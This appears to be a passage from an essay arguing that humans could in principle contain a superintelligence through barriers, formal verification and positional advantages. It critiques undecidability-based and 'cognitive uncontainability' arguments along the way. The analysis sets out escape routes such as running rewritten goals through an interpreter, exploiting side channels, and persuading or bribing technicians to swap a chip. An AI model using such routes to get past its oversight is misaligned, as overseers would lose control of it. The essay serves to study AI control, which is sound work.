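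However, neither of Rudnick's cheats breaks a law of physics. If those laws are the only rules, designers can take extra time and use a stronger computer, and they would be foolish not to. They can spend years on a safeguard before they switch the machine on, run the machine slowly, and use other computers to search for weaknesses. Rudnick's own account of how a person might beat AlphaZero therefore implies that less intelligent humans might control a superintelligence.

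Chess is a good test of skill because its rules make the players equal in most other respects. They start with the same pieces and take turns, and neither begins in a position that is known to be lost. The laws of physics don't guarantee opponents this kind of equality.

The order of play alone can decide a game. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, describes a game between two players, D and R, using this table:

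| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

D picks a row. R sees which row it is and picks a column, and wins if the letter where the row and column meet is *a*. R can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. But if R has to go first, D can always answer with a row that stops R from getting an *a*, because every column contains a *b* and a *c*. D would win every time even if R were a superintelligence and D were a child.

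This doesn't always favour the designer. Someone who finishes a safeguard and then switches on the machine lets it study the safeguard before replying, which is R's advantage in the original game. But the designer also decides part of the table by choosing the machine's hardware and connections. Ashby gives another table in which R can always get an *a* but, if D plays properly, can never get a *c*, however intelligent R is.

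Resources matter as well, as they do in chess when a strong player starts without a queen. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that the imminent danger comes from how much critical infrastructure an AI controls, not from how intelligent it is. It also argues that compulsory delays, such as waiting for authorisation, hold superintelligent agents back disproportionately. Suppose a plan takes 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for approvals. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than people would finish the thinking in about two hours but still wait 10 days, so it would be only about ten times faster overall. The paper concedes that such measures fail if the machine gets around the checks before anyone can respond and uses its new powers at once, and whether it could do that depends on the checks.

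### A goal that lasts and a machine that agrees

Rudnick then considers two cases in which people seem to limit something more intelligent than themselves. Neither case involves a barrier, so neither bears directly on Menezes's premise, but either would refute premise 5.

In one scenario, designers give a seed AI a goal before it becomes superintelligent. A rational machine would judge any change to its goal by the goal it already has. A chess program that aims to win, for example, would not switch to aiming to lose, because that would make it less likely to win. The goal therefore survives each round of self-improvement and eventually guides a superintelligence that the designers could never have controlled directly.

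In the other case, the superintelligence consents. Rudnick takes from Yudkowsky the idea that a self-modifying AI might treat the code people wrote for it as information about what they thought it should do. It could then decide to follow the safety code or ignore it. Consent is possible even if nobody programmed the machine's mind. For example, people could ask a copy of a human brain running on a very fast computer not to harm anyone, and it might agree. Rudnick thinks such agreement may be unlikely, since we would hardly obey a suggestion from an ant, but accepts that a single possible case is enough to refute premise 5.

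### Significant and insignificant control

Rudnick replies that these are only cases of *insignificant* control. Some limits are too trivial to count as solutions to the control problem. For example, a machine built on Earth can't affect anything outside its light cone (the region that a signal travelling at the speed of light could reach), but its designers can't take credit for that. Rudnick therefore counts a limit as significant only if it wouldn't have existed without human intervention and lasts as long as the machine does. Rudnick rewrites premises 3 and 5 to cover only significant limits. The early goal and the consent no longer count, because the machine might abandon the goal or withdraw its consent.

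These conditions still let in trivial cases. If the designers switch the machine on a year late, its signals will reach a star ten light-years away a year later than they otherwise would have, so the machine can never influence that year of the star's history. The designers caused this limit and it is permanent, but they didn't need to be more intelligent than the machine. A defender could add a third condition, that the limit has to matter to us.

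The confusion between a limit that might lapse and one that does is harder to repair. If a superintelligence kept its early goal for ten thousand years and then wore out, its designers would have been responsible for a limit that lasted as long as the machine did. That limit would meet both of Rudnick's conditions, but the designers would have been less intelligent than the machine, so the revised premise 5 would be false. Rudnick doesn't show that this case is contradictory, and argues only that we can't know in advance that the goal will last.

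To exclude such cases, Rudnick would have to require that the designers can *guarantee* the limit for the machine's whole life. The original argument was supposed to show that humans cannot limit a superintelligence, but the revised one could show at most that they cannot guarantee a limit for as long as the machine exists. That is close to Yampolskiy's view. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lists among the premises of his argument that a guarantee of permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. Another premise is that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, which is a fact about the history of engineering, not about the meaning of a word.

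Rudnick's examples of how a limit might stop working are empirical too. Gandhi would presumably have refused to press a button that made him want to kill people, but Rudnick notes that brain damage could have changed his moral judgement, and then he might have pressed it. Similarly, a cosmic ray could flip a bit in a superintelligence's memory and change its goal.

The chance that a random bit flip changes a machine's goal depends on the hardware. Suppose a stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a given period. If the designers store three copies separately and the machine always goes with the majority, an error requires at least two copies to flip. If the flips are independent, the chance of this is about three in a trillion. Engineers may never get it down to zero, but that doesn't make a change of goal logically necessary. There is no contradiction in a universe without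 cosmic rays, or in a machine that happens never to suffer a harmful flip.

Requiring a guarantee also makes intelligence irrelevant. Rudnick allows that a "super-superintelligence" might control an ordinary superintelligence, but a cosmic ray could undo any limits it set as easily as ours. If the possibility of failure makes a limit insignificant, nobody can significantly limit anything, and the revised premise 5 is true only because it covers no cases.

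*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a more usable standard. It defines control as the ability to set achievable goals that wouldn't come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Much like Rudnick's first condition, this rules out trivial cases, such as humanity controlling the sunrise. What counts as reliable depends on the context. The paper mentions equipment whose operators aim to keep it working 95 per cent of the time, which would be far too low for a machine that might kill everyone. Reaching 99.9999 per cent would be difficult, but engineers might achieve it, so requiring it doesn't make control a contradiction.

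### Control as making something impossible

A defender could give a better reason to set aside the two counterexamples, which is that perhaps people control a machine only when they make it *unable* to do something. A machine that keeps its goal because it wants to, or follows instructions because it has agreed to, is still able to do otherwise.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit similarly holds that people are unfree if someone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never uses it (Rost, 2026, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*). A tenant whose landlord could evict them on a whim is unfree in this sense, however kind the landlord is. Rost argues that a superintelligence far more capable than its overseers would have such a capacity even if it were perfectly benevolent.

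Premise 5 would then be that anyone who makes a superintelligence unable to do something must be at least as intelligent as it is. This seems to be the strongest version of Rudnick's argument. It excludes the early goal and the consent without requiring a lifelong guarantee, and like Menezes's premise, it is about barriers.

But it still needs support, and the fungus example is still a problem for it. Rost doesn't treat human control as contradictory. According to Rost, one way to get a superintelligence to accept limits would be an architecture that makes them impossible to get around at any level of intelligence. Nobody has demonstrated this at the relevant level of capability, but Rost describes it as an area of active research. Another possibility is that the machine lacks the ability to get around the limits. Rost says this contradicts the assumption about how capable the machine is,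 but that assumption again only compares the machine with people.

The best support for the repaired premise may come from Ashby's law of requisite variety. As Chin and colleagues describe it, a system can reliably achieve its goals only if it can counteract the disturbances its environment produces. Here the superintelligence produces the disturbances, and its human designer has to counteract them. If the machine has a million possible moves and each needs a different reply, a designer with only a thousand replies will sometimes fail to counteract one. This argument is mathematical and doesn't depend on any definition of intelligence.

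However, the argument works only if each move needs a different reply. Ashby sets aside tables in which an outcome repeats within a column, because the regulator, R, can then use one reply against several moves, which makes the game too easy to be interesting. An effective barrier is such a column, with the outcome "the machine's goals stay locked" in every row, so the designer doesn't need to know which move the machine will make.

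Ashby illustrates the difference with a fencer and a tortoise. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent closely and parry each thrust, while a tortoise's shell protects it from bites and blows without any information about them. A human fencing with a superintelligence would surely lose, and a safeguard that relied on predicting the machine's next move would fail too. But a shell doesn't have to be more intelligent than the animal biting it, and natural selection produced the tortoise's without any intelligence. Shells sometimes fail, as when an eagle drops a tortoise onto rocks, and a superintelligence might find a way past every shell-like safeguard that people could build. That would be an empirical finding about those safeguards, though, since it would not be a contradiction for one of them to hold.

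## Does the theory of computation prove the claim?

The definition of superintelligence doesn't entail the premise on its own, but it might when combined with a theorem about what computers can do. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) offer roughly this kind of theorem. They argue that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible because of limits inherent in computing, which no progress in engineering could remove. Their proof relies on a 1930s result about whether programs ever stop.

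### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten and stops at zero will finish, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number, with no instruction to stop, will not. For other programs, it is much harder to tell. For example, a program could try every combination of positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, and stop if it finds one for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Pierre de Fermat claimed around 1637 that there are no such numbers, but nobody knew for certain that the program would run forever until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's claim in the 1990s.

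The halting problem is to find one algorithm that takes any program and any input and correctly reports, in a finite time, whether the program will ever stop on that input. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no such algorithm exists. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question like this one undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly for every input.

A modern version of the proof is short. Suppose someone has written such an algorithm, called Halt. We can then write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program P and does the following:

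1. Use Halt to find out whether P stops when its input is its own text.
2. If the answer is yes, loop forever. If the answer is no, stop.

Contrary can be given its own text as input. If Halt predicts that Contrary will stop, Contrary loops forever, and if Halt predicts that Contrary will loop forever, Contrary stops. Halt is wrong either way, so no such algorithm can exist. The proof makes no assumption about how Halt works or how clever its author was.

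Turing also described a universal machine, which can read a description of any other computing machine, together with an input, and produce the same result that machine would. An ordinary laptop is a universal machine, except that its memory is limited.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as its input and acts on the world according to its output. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. The controller therefore needs a way to tell whether R will do harm when its input is D. To show that no algorithm can do this for every program and input, they take an arbitrary program T and an input I, and build a program called HaltHarm:

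1. Run T on I.
2. Then run HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

Running T harms nobody, because T has no connection to the outside world. HarmHumans starts only if T finishes. So HaltHarm harms people exactly when T halts on I, and anyone with a perfect harm-checker could use it to find out whether any given program halts. If T searched for counterexamples to Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, the checker would have to settle the theorem. Since no algorithm solves the halting problem, there is no perfect harm-checker.

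Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises this to properties of what a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program has it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is more than a thousand lines long, which an algorithm can easily check. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that we may not even be able to decide whether a given machine is superintelligent.

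The argument so far concerns arbitrary programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, the paper assumes that, because R and the state of the world are arbitrarily complex, R must be able to simulate a universal machine and R's input must include every input that a universal machine could run. The paper also assumes that the language of R contains at least one instruction that harms humans.

The part about universality is plausible. Turing remarked that a person with paper, a pencil and a rubber, working under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine, and a superintelligence could presumably do as much. The part about the harmful instruction is more questionable, because it assumes that nothing would prevent the instruction from causing harm. A designer could make that assumption false by disconnecting whatever HarmHumans operates, unless the machine could find another way to do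 harm. The debate about barriers is about whether it could.

"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" also concedes that approximate solutions have led to progress on other incomputable problems, such as checking source code. It says that, in the best case, containment would mean accepting an arbitrarily small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful.

### What the theorem rules out

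The theorem rules out a single checker that works for all programs, but not a proof about one particular program. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people can predict whether some programs will halt. A designer who wants a program with a certain property can write one with that property in mind and discard any draft that is too hard to analyse.

A defender of the theorem could correctly reply that choosing one program isn't enough if that program is universal, because its inputs can describe any program, and no algorithm can sort all programs into harmful and harmless. But some facts about a universal program hold for every input. For example, if a machine's only output channel carries legal chess moves, the machine will output a legal move or nothing, whatever program it is simulating.

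The theorem also doesn't depend on intelligence. HaltHarm is two lines long, and a laptop meets the assumption about universality. If the theorem showed that nobody can contain a superintelligence, it would show the same about laptops. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that we run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety, and that we are confident for practical purposes that our phones won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, partly because systems that learn are harder to predict. That doubt is reasonable, but it is a claim about how learning systems behave and doesn't depend on Turing's theorem.

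The theorem also doesn't put humans at a special disadvantage. A superintelligence couldn't write a perfect harm-checker either. It would have no general method for telling whether the successors it might build would keep its goals, or whether an arbitrary guard program has a flaw. Menezes's premise is about a gap between human designers and a more capable machine, but undecidability limits both in the same way.

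Finally, the definition of "containable" requires the controller to let every harmless action through. A controller that blocks everything is a very simple algorithm and never permits any harm. Alfonseca and colleagues mention this option, giving the example of shutting the machine in a Faraday cage, but object that it would give up the machine's benefits. But a controller could also block every harmful action and only some of the harmless ones. Suppose that "harmless" has a precise meaning, as Alfonseca and colleagues assume for the sake of argument, and that a machine proposes 1,000 actions, 50 of which are harmful. The controller proves that 700 are harmless, lets those through and blocks the rest. It blocks all 50 harmful actions, along with 250 harmless ones.

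Whether a checker errs by approving harmful plans or by blocking safe ones therefore matters more than how rarely it errs. A checker that wrongly approves one plan in a billion would be dangerous, since a superintelligence could search for that plan. A checker that errs only by blocking safe plans would still block a harmful plan that had been made hard to analyse.

### Predicting a rewrite and preventing one

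The controller that Alfonseca and colleagues describe disables the machine whenever it predicts harm. They assume that disabling works, and show only that the controller can't always determine when to do it. Menezes's premise is about whether a barrier will hold, so it doesn't follow from their proof, even if the proof is correct.

Adapting their construction to self-modification shows the difference. For any program T and input I, we can write a program that simulates T on I and then overwrites its own first line. This program modifies itself exactly when T halts on I. A perfect checker for self-modification would therefore solve the halting problem, so whether an arbitrary program will ever modify itself is undecidable.

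Now suppose the designer puts the program in read-only memory, on a chip with no circuitry for changing its contents after manufacture. If T halts, the program reaches the command to overwrite its first line, but the command has no effect. If T doesn't halt, the program never reaches the command. The stored code stays the same in both cases, so the designer doesn't need to know whether T halts.

On such a machine, the answer to "Will this program rewrite its stored code?" is "no" for every program, so a checker that always answers "no" decides the question correctly. The designer made the question decidable by changing the machine, without learning anything new about programs. Someone might still find a way to alter the chip, but that depends on the chip and on who can reach it, and no theorem about halting implies that anyone will succeed.

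### New code in a frozen program

A defender of the premise could reply, with good reason, that read-only memory may preserve a machine's program without preserving its behaviour. A universal machine never changes its own rules, yet it can behave like any other machine because its input includes a description of that machine. Similarly, an interpreter for a programming language can sit in read-only memory and run any program written in that language. A superintelligence with a frozen program could write a new program with different goals, keep it in working memory as data, and run it, which might completely change the machine's behaviour.

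Many processors can block the execution of instructions from parts of memory that hold data. That wouldn't stop a program from modifying itself through an interpreter, because the processor executes only the interpreter, which reads the data and does what it describes. If every superintelligence is universal, as Alfonseca and colleagues assume, every one can run such an interpreter.

This seems to be the best argument for the premise from the theory of computation. It shows that burning a program into a chip isn't enough to keep a machine's behavior from changing. But it doesn't rule out that something else could be enough, because a machine can run a program without giving it control. Similarly, a person can work out with pencil and paper what a ruthless opponent would do without becoming ruthless, and the person still decides what to do with the answer.

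Similarly, the frozen program determines what happens to the output of any new code. Suppose the designer has the machine score every proposed action with a frozen utility function and carry out only the one with the highest score. New code can then propose any action, but the frozen function still determines which one the machine carries out. If the designer instead connects the interpreter's output directly to the motors, the frozen program controls almost nothing. Universality implies that a superintelligence can compute what any other program would do, but not that it can act on the result.

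This protection depends on how well the frozen part works. If it scores plans using predictions from the new code, those predictions could be false, and the old utility function would then approve plans it should have scored low. So the designer needs some assurance that the frozen part works as intended, whatever the rest of the machine sends it.

### Programs that come with proofs

Formal verification can sometimes provide that assurance. It is a mathematical proof, with each step checked by a computer, that a program has a stated property. Alfonseca and colleagues reject this approach for superintelligence. They say it is available only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, with uses in areas such as train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence would take the state of the world as its input. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will verify an entire superintelligence.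 But a barrier can be a small program however large the superintelligence is, and designers can restrict the barrier as much as they like.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed building a whole infrastructure this way. Powerful AI systems would consist of proof-carrying code, software that comes with a formal proof that it will satisfy a given specification. The hardware would check the proof and run only code that has a valid one. Secure hardware would also enforce rules for changing the rules, such as requiring a vote. People would write the specifications with help from AI. An AI could write the code and the proofs, but not the program that checks the proofs.

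Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the deployed code would not be neural networks, because the inner workings of systems such as language models look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and other tools would then extract these and turn them into ordinary code. The plan is demanding, and they admit that some of its components don't exist yet. But their central claim, that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible," directly contradicts Menezes.

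They are pessimistic about anything less than proof, and on this point they are closer to Menezes. They argue that because even the largest computer has a finite number of states, the system can violate any safety property that has no proof, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find out how. However, this applies only where no proof *exists*. A barrier that nobody has yet proved sound may still be sound, just as Fermat's claim was true for more than three centuries before Wiles proved it.

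Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, reply more directly to the undecidability results. They accept that no algorithm can tell, for an arbitrary AI, whether its outputs will always meet a given standard, and conclude that designers shouldn't start with an arbitrary AI. Designers can instead start with a few components that provably have the desired property, and a few ways of combining them that provably preserve it. They can build infinitely many systems from these, all of which will have the property.

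Their simplest example is halting. One layer of a standard neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always finishes, and so does a stack of a hundred layers. In principle, we could then test the network on every possible input, but this is usually hopeless in practice because there are 2^L inputs of L bits, which is over 10^30 for only 100 bits.

Melo and colleagues suggest a filter instead. A separate program, the judge, checks each output of the network. The system passes on the outputs that the judge approves and replaces the rest with a default output that the judge is known to accept. Provided that the network always halts, the filtered system always meets the judge's standard, even if nobody understands the network. They say the hard part is writing a judge that captures what people want.

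The original problem returns when an AI agent calls a language model in a loop. The model takes a limited time to produce each piece of text, but the agent may never stop. A judge that approves each output separately also hasn't judged the whole sequence. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter or similar mechanism that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps, which limits what it can do over long periods. They also stress that always halting makes a system's alignment decidable but doesn't guarantee that the system is aligned. Deciding it could still take far too long, since a computer with a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states.

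### Checking is easier than finding

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so the search can take centuries. But a simple program can check whether each step of a finished formal proof follows from the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the proof language Metamath that is only 300 lines of Python. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, concludes that it doesn't matter in practice if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the AI try again.

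In November 2026, for example, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI system Claude, and it is 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Reading it at one line per second would take more than six months without a break. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the day after its release.

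The people who checked the proof needed to know only that it was valid and that it proved the right statement, so they didn't have to follow the argument. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in number theory had vetted it carefully. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof, and two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an invalid proof. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of the independent checkers took less than half an hour.

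The communities ran these checks on an inert export of the proof, so that any malicious code in the source files couldn't interfere. They could therefore have reached the same verdict if the proof had come from someone or something they didn't trust at all.

This counts against the idea that only an equal mind can hold a more intelligent one to a standard. A superintelligence has no better chance than a schoolchild of getting a false theorem past a correct checker, because no valid proof exists. The checker blocks false proofs but doesn't by itself prevent self-modification. To use it for that, designers could let a machine change its program only after proving that the new version keeps the old utility function. This kind of requirement has a precedent in the Gödel machine, which must prove that a rewrite will increase its expected utility. The requirement would also block some harmless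 improvements, since a machine may be unable to prove that a good change is good.

### What engineers have verified

Until recently, proofs about software took too much work for most purposes. The best-known program with such a proof is seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that decides what other programs may do). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

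AI has changed this quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs show that each of 239 test programs that call functions in the libraries will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so ordinary testing could not have shown this.

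The guarantee applies only to programs that run as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a model of the Linux operating system. As EconoTimes notes, it doesn't establish that the libraries have no other bugs. The restriction to RISC-V is probably the least serious of these limits. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof that covers a complete Linux process on x86, a processor design that is harder to model but much more widely used.

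A more general limit is that somebody has to specify what the program should do. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove key security properties of the code behind the messaging service Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. The proof checker can't verify that those specifications and descriptions match what people want or how the processor works. If they contain a mistake, the proof may be valid but prove the wrong thing. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easier to produce.

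In this respect, a barrier against self-modification is easier to verify than one against harm. Nobody knows how to define harm to people exactly, but "These 4,096 bytes never change" is already close to a formal specification. A specification that also covered new code in working memory would be longer, because it would have to state what that code may control. But it could still refer to memory, signals and permissions, without defining human welfare.

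### From the model to the physical machine

Every such proof is about a mathematical model of a machine, and an actual machine can behave in ways the model leaves out. For example, *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* points out that the Signal proof doesn't cover side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical traces of a computation, such as how long it takes or how much power it uses. A program can leak its keys this way even if it has all the security properties that were proved.

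The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has a more radical doubt, which Yampolskiy quotes as part of a wider case that AI is uncontrollable. Goertzel says that even if someone designed a provably safe AI based on current physics, the proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. This is a fair objection to anyone who promises absolute certainty, but a weaker reason to expect barriers to fail. Bridges designed using Newton's mechanics stayed up after physicists replaced it, because the new theories give almost exactly the same results for bridges. A superintelligence might deliberately look for the unusual conditions in which a theory breaks down, but it would also have to produce those conditions from behind the barrier.

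Tegmark and Omohundro leave the physical problem open. Their list of open challenges includes working out how far a real device can depart from its mathematical model, and proving that a device's sensors would detect every physically possible attack. They concede that an adversary with enough energy can probably destroy any hardware, so they suggest making destruction useless to the attacker, for example with chips that erase their cryptographic keys when they detect tampering. They also expect that AI systems could persuade, bribe or blackmail the people in charge of a safeguard, so they want secure hardware to enforce the rules that small groups of people enforce now. A machine that smashed its own read-only chip might only disable itself, but it could get a new program by persuading a technician to replace the chip, and a proof about the old chip wouldn't rule that out.

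## Does greater intelligence always find a way round a barrier?

A designer who trusts read-only memory may forget that a technician can replace the chip, and a much more intelligent mind might notice ways out that no human would think of. This suggests an argument for the premise that needs neither a definition nor a theorem. We cannot list everything a superintelligence might try, so we cannot know that we have blocked it all, and we should expect it to find something we missed. This argument is better than trying to derive the premise from a definition, because it starts from the fact that people often overlook possibilities that matter.

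### Strategies that nobody foresees

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we cannot predict all the strategies it might use. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, uses the chess computer Deep Blue as the classic example. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue must sometimes fail to predict its moves.

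People can sometimes predict the result of a game without being able to predict the moves. An ordinary player couldn't say how Deep Blue would win, but could be fairly sure that it would. Sometimes the predictable result is that the more intelligent player won't win. Nobody knows which square a superintelligence would choose first at noughts and crosses, but it won't beat an opponent who knows the basic strategy. A program can also surprise people without being more intelligent than they are. According to Arbital, a less capable program may search among options that people find hard to think about, and we can see most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things in this way.

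Strong uncontainability is a more worrying case, in which the agent knows facts that we don't. Someone in the tenth century guessing how people in the twentieth would cool their houses might suggest building somewhere cooler, or diverting a stream through the living room. They wouldn't think of an air conditioner. Even if they saw a complete blueprint of one, they wouldn't expect it to work, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature or what electricity can do. A superintelligence might similarly defeat a barrier with a plan that looks harmless to us, in which case having people review its plans in advance wouldn't help.

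How likely a machine is to find a way round a barrier depends on the domain in which it acts. Yudkowsky calls a domain rich if it is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best strategies, and if we don't know enough about it to set firm limits on what someone could achieve. Noughts and crosses, considered purely as a set of rules, is narrow. Chess and Go are richer, and the human brain, the internet and the physical world are richer still. A game of noughts and crosses on an actual table is also quite rich, because the players can do things that the rules don't mention. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of a machine that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

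Yudkowsky therefore thinks that almost all real-world problems are rich, or may be for all we know. But he concludes that no agent can be strongly uncontainable in every domain, because people can contain any agent at noughts and crosses if it has no real opponent to manipulate. He also thinks we should give every superintelligence at least a one-in-three chance of being uncontainable, unless its options are as limited as those of a machine that only reports whether statements are provable in standard set theory. If uncontainability were part of the meaning of "superintelligence", that probability would be 1.

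Yudkowsky sees two main reasons to expect strong uncontainability in a given domain. The domain may be complicated and poorly understood, as human psychology is, and people may already have found surprising ways to exploit it. History also gives some support, since people in the tenth century couldn't have anticipated the twentieth, and it would be odd if we were the first generation to get the laws of nature completely right.

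However, we may understand a domain well enough to know that some things are impossible in it. Chemists know precisely what the rules of chemical reactions are and why they hold, so we can be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. The apparent absence of aliens is weaker evidence of a limit. If faster-than-light travel were possible, some older civilisation would probably have worked out how and reached us by now.

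The answer depends on the barrier. If a guard decides whether to open a door, the barrier relies on human psychology, so the case for uncontainability is strong. A machine in a sealed computer that can output only "yes" or "no" has far fewer ways to affect anything. Yudkowsky leaves open whether the highest reasonable probability that such a machine is contained is closer to 20 or 80 per cent, and either estimate would be a judgement about computers and physics.

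### Ruling out strategies without listing them

We can sometimes rule out a whole class of a machine's strategies at once. The argument wrongly assumes that we have to list strategies to block them. We can see this in the best-known sliding-block puzzle, the kind of puzzle Menezes uses as a worked example.

The fifteen puzzle is a square frame that holds 15 numbered tiles and one empty space. The player slides a tile into the space, which leaves a new space behind it. The American puzzle-maker Sam Loyd offered $1,000 to anyone who could start with the tiles in order except that 14 and 15 had changed places, and put those two right. Nobody collected the prize, because it is impossible:

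1. Colour the 16 positions like a chessboard. Each slide moves the empty space to a position of the other colour.
2. The space has to finish where it started, so the number of slides must be even.
3. Each slide swaps the space with one tile, so the player makes an even number of swaps.
4. An even number of swaps can never have the same overall effect as a single swap, and exchanging 14 and 15 is a single swap.

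The tiles can reach more than ten trillion arrangements, and a player can make any number of slides. The proof covers every sequence of slides, including those nobody has thought of. A superintelligence that could only slide the tiles would do no better than a child at Loyd's challenge. With a screwdriver, either could lever out two tiles and swap them.

The example of lead and gold works in the same way. We don't need to try every alchemical recipe to know that none can turn lead into gold. A chemical reaction rearranges the electrons around atoms but leaves their nuclei unchanged, and lead and gold have different nuclei, so every recipe fails for the same reason. Physicists have since made tiny amounts of gold from lead in a particle collider, which acts on the nuclei. This doesn't contradict the chemists' claim, which was only about chemical reactions.

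To stop a machine from rewriting its utility function, a designer only needs to find something that every successful attack would require, such as a physical connection to the memory chip, and make sure the machine can't get it. The designer doesn't have to imagine every attack. The designer could be wrong about whether the machine can get it, but that is a specific belief that other people can examine and test.

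The argument also infers that a barrier will fail from the fact that we don't know whether it will hold. Suppose a designer can't exclude every attack in this way, and can say only that no one has found one that works. We should conclude that the barrier may or may not hold, but Menezes's premise is that it won't. If a dozen experts have searched for a flaw for years without success, that is some evidence that there isn't one, though how much depends on how likely they were to find it. A superintelligence would be much better at searching, so their failure is weaker evidence about what it would find than about what another dozen experts would find, but that doesn't show that a flaw exists.

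### Chess without a queen

Most barriers are harder to get past than an unlocked door but easier than Loyd's puzzle, which is impossible. The designer of such a barrier may have advantages in position, time or resources that make up for being less intelligent. Chess players can measure this kind of trade-off because they have long given odds, which means removing some of the stronger player's pieces to even out the game.

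A forum discussion about the limits of superintelligence included an estimate of how well the chess program AlphaZero would play without its queen. The estimate was based on Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 10 points in every 11 games, with a draw counting as half a point. With AlphaZero at about 3,500 and a pawn worth about 200 points, AlphaZero without its queen would play like an ordinary club player rated about 1,500. A grandmaster rated 2,500 should score about 997 points in 1,000 games against such a player.

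This was a reasonable guess, given how engines used to play. According to *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025), before 2023 even the top engines couldn't consistently beat players rated above 2,000 at odds. A normal engine evaluates each move as if its opponent will find the best reply. When it starts without a queen, it rates nearly every move as hopeless, so it has little basis for choosing a tricky move over a dull one.

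The volunteers behind the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero changed this by training versions of it for odds games. A contributor quoted in Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describes the training. One network starts without one of its pieces and plays against another that imitates human players, and the two never switch colours. After several hundred thousand games, the engine has learned how to play from a bad position and what mistakes to expect from people.

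Joshi added a new search method in which the engine briefly examines each of the opponent's possible replies, then fixes its estimate of how likely each one is. However much longer it searches, it still assumes that the opponent sees only as far as that brief search. With the old method, an engine without its queen won 35 per cent of games against a fixed opponent when it examined 800 positions per move, but only 25 per cent when it examined 20,000, because the longer search made its estimates too pessimistic for it to set traps. With Joshi's method, it won 58 and 82 per cent.

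The results in fast games don't fit the forum estimate. Restrepo, in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, quotes a report by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the engines on his home computers. In July 2025 the engine, playing without its queen, beat the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest, who was rated 2,532 and had once been fifth in the world, by three games to one with three minutes per player. Ehlvest said he lost mainly because he moved faster than he needed to. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players alive, only drew a match at queen odds with even less time. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, adds that Nakamura lost 9.5 to 4.5 when the engine gave up a rook and 14 to 2 when it gave up a knight.

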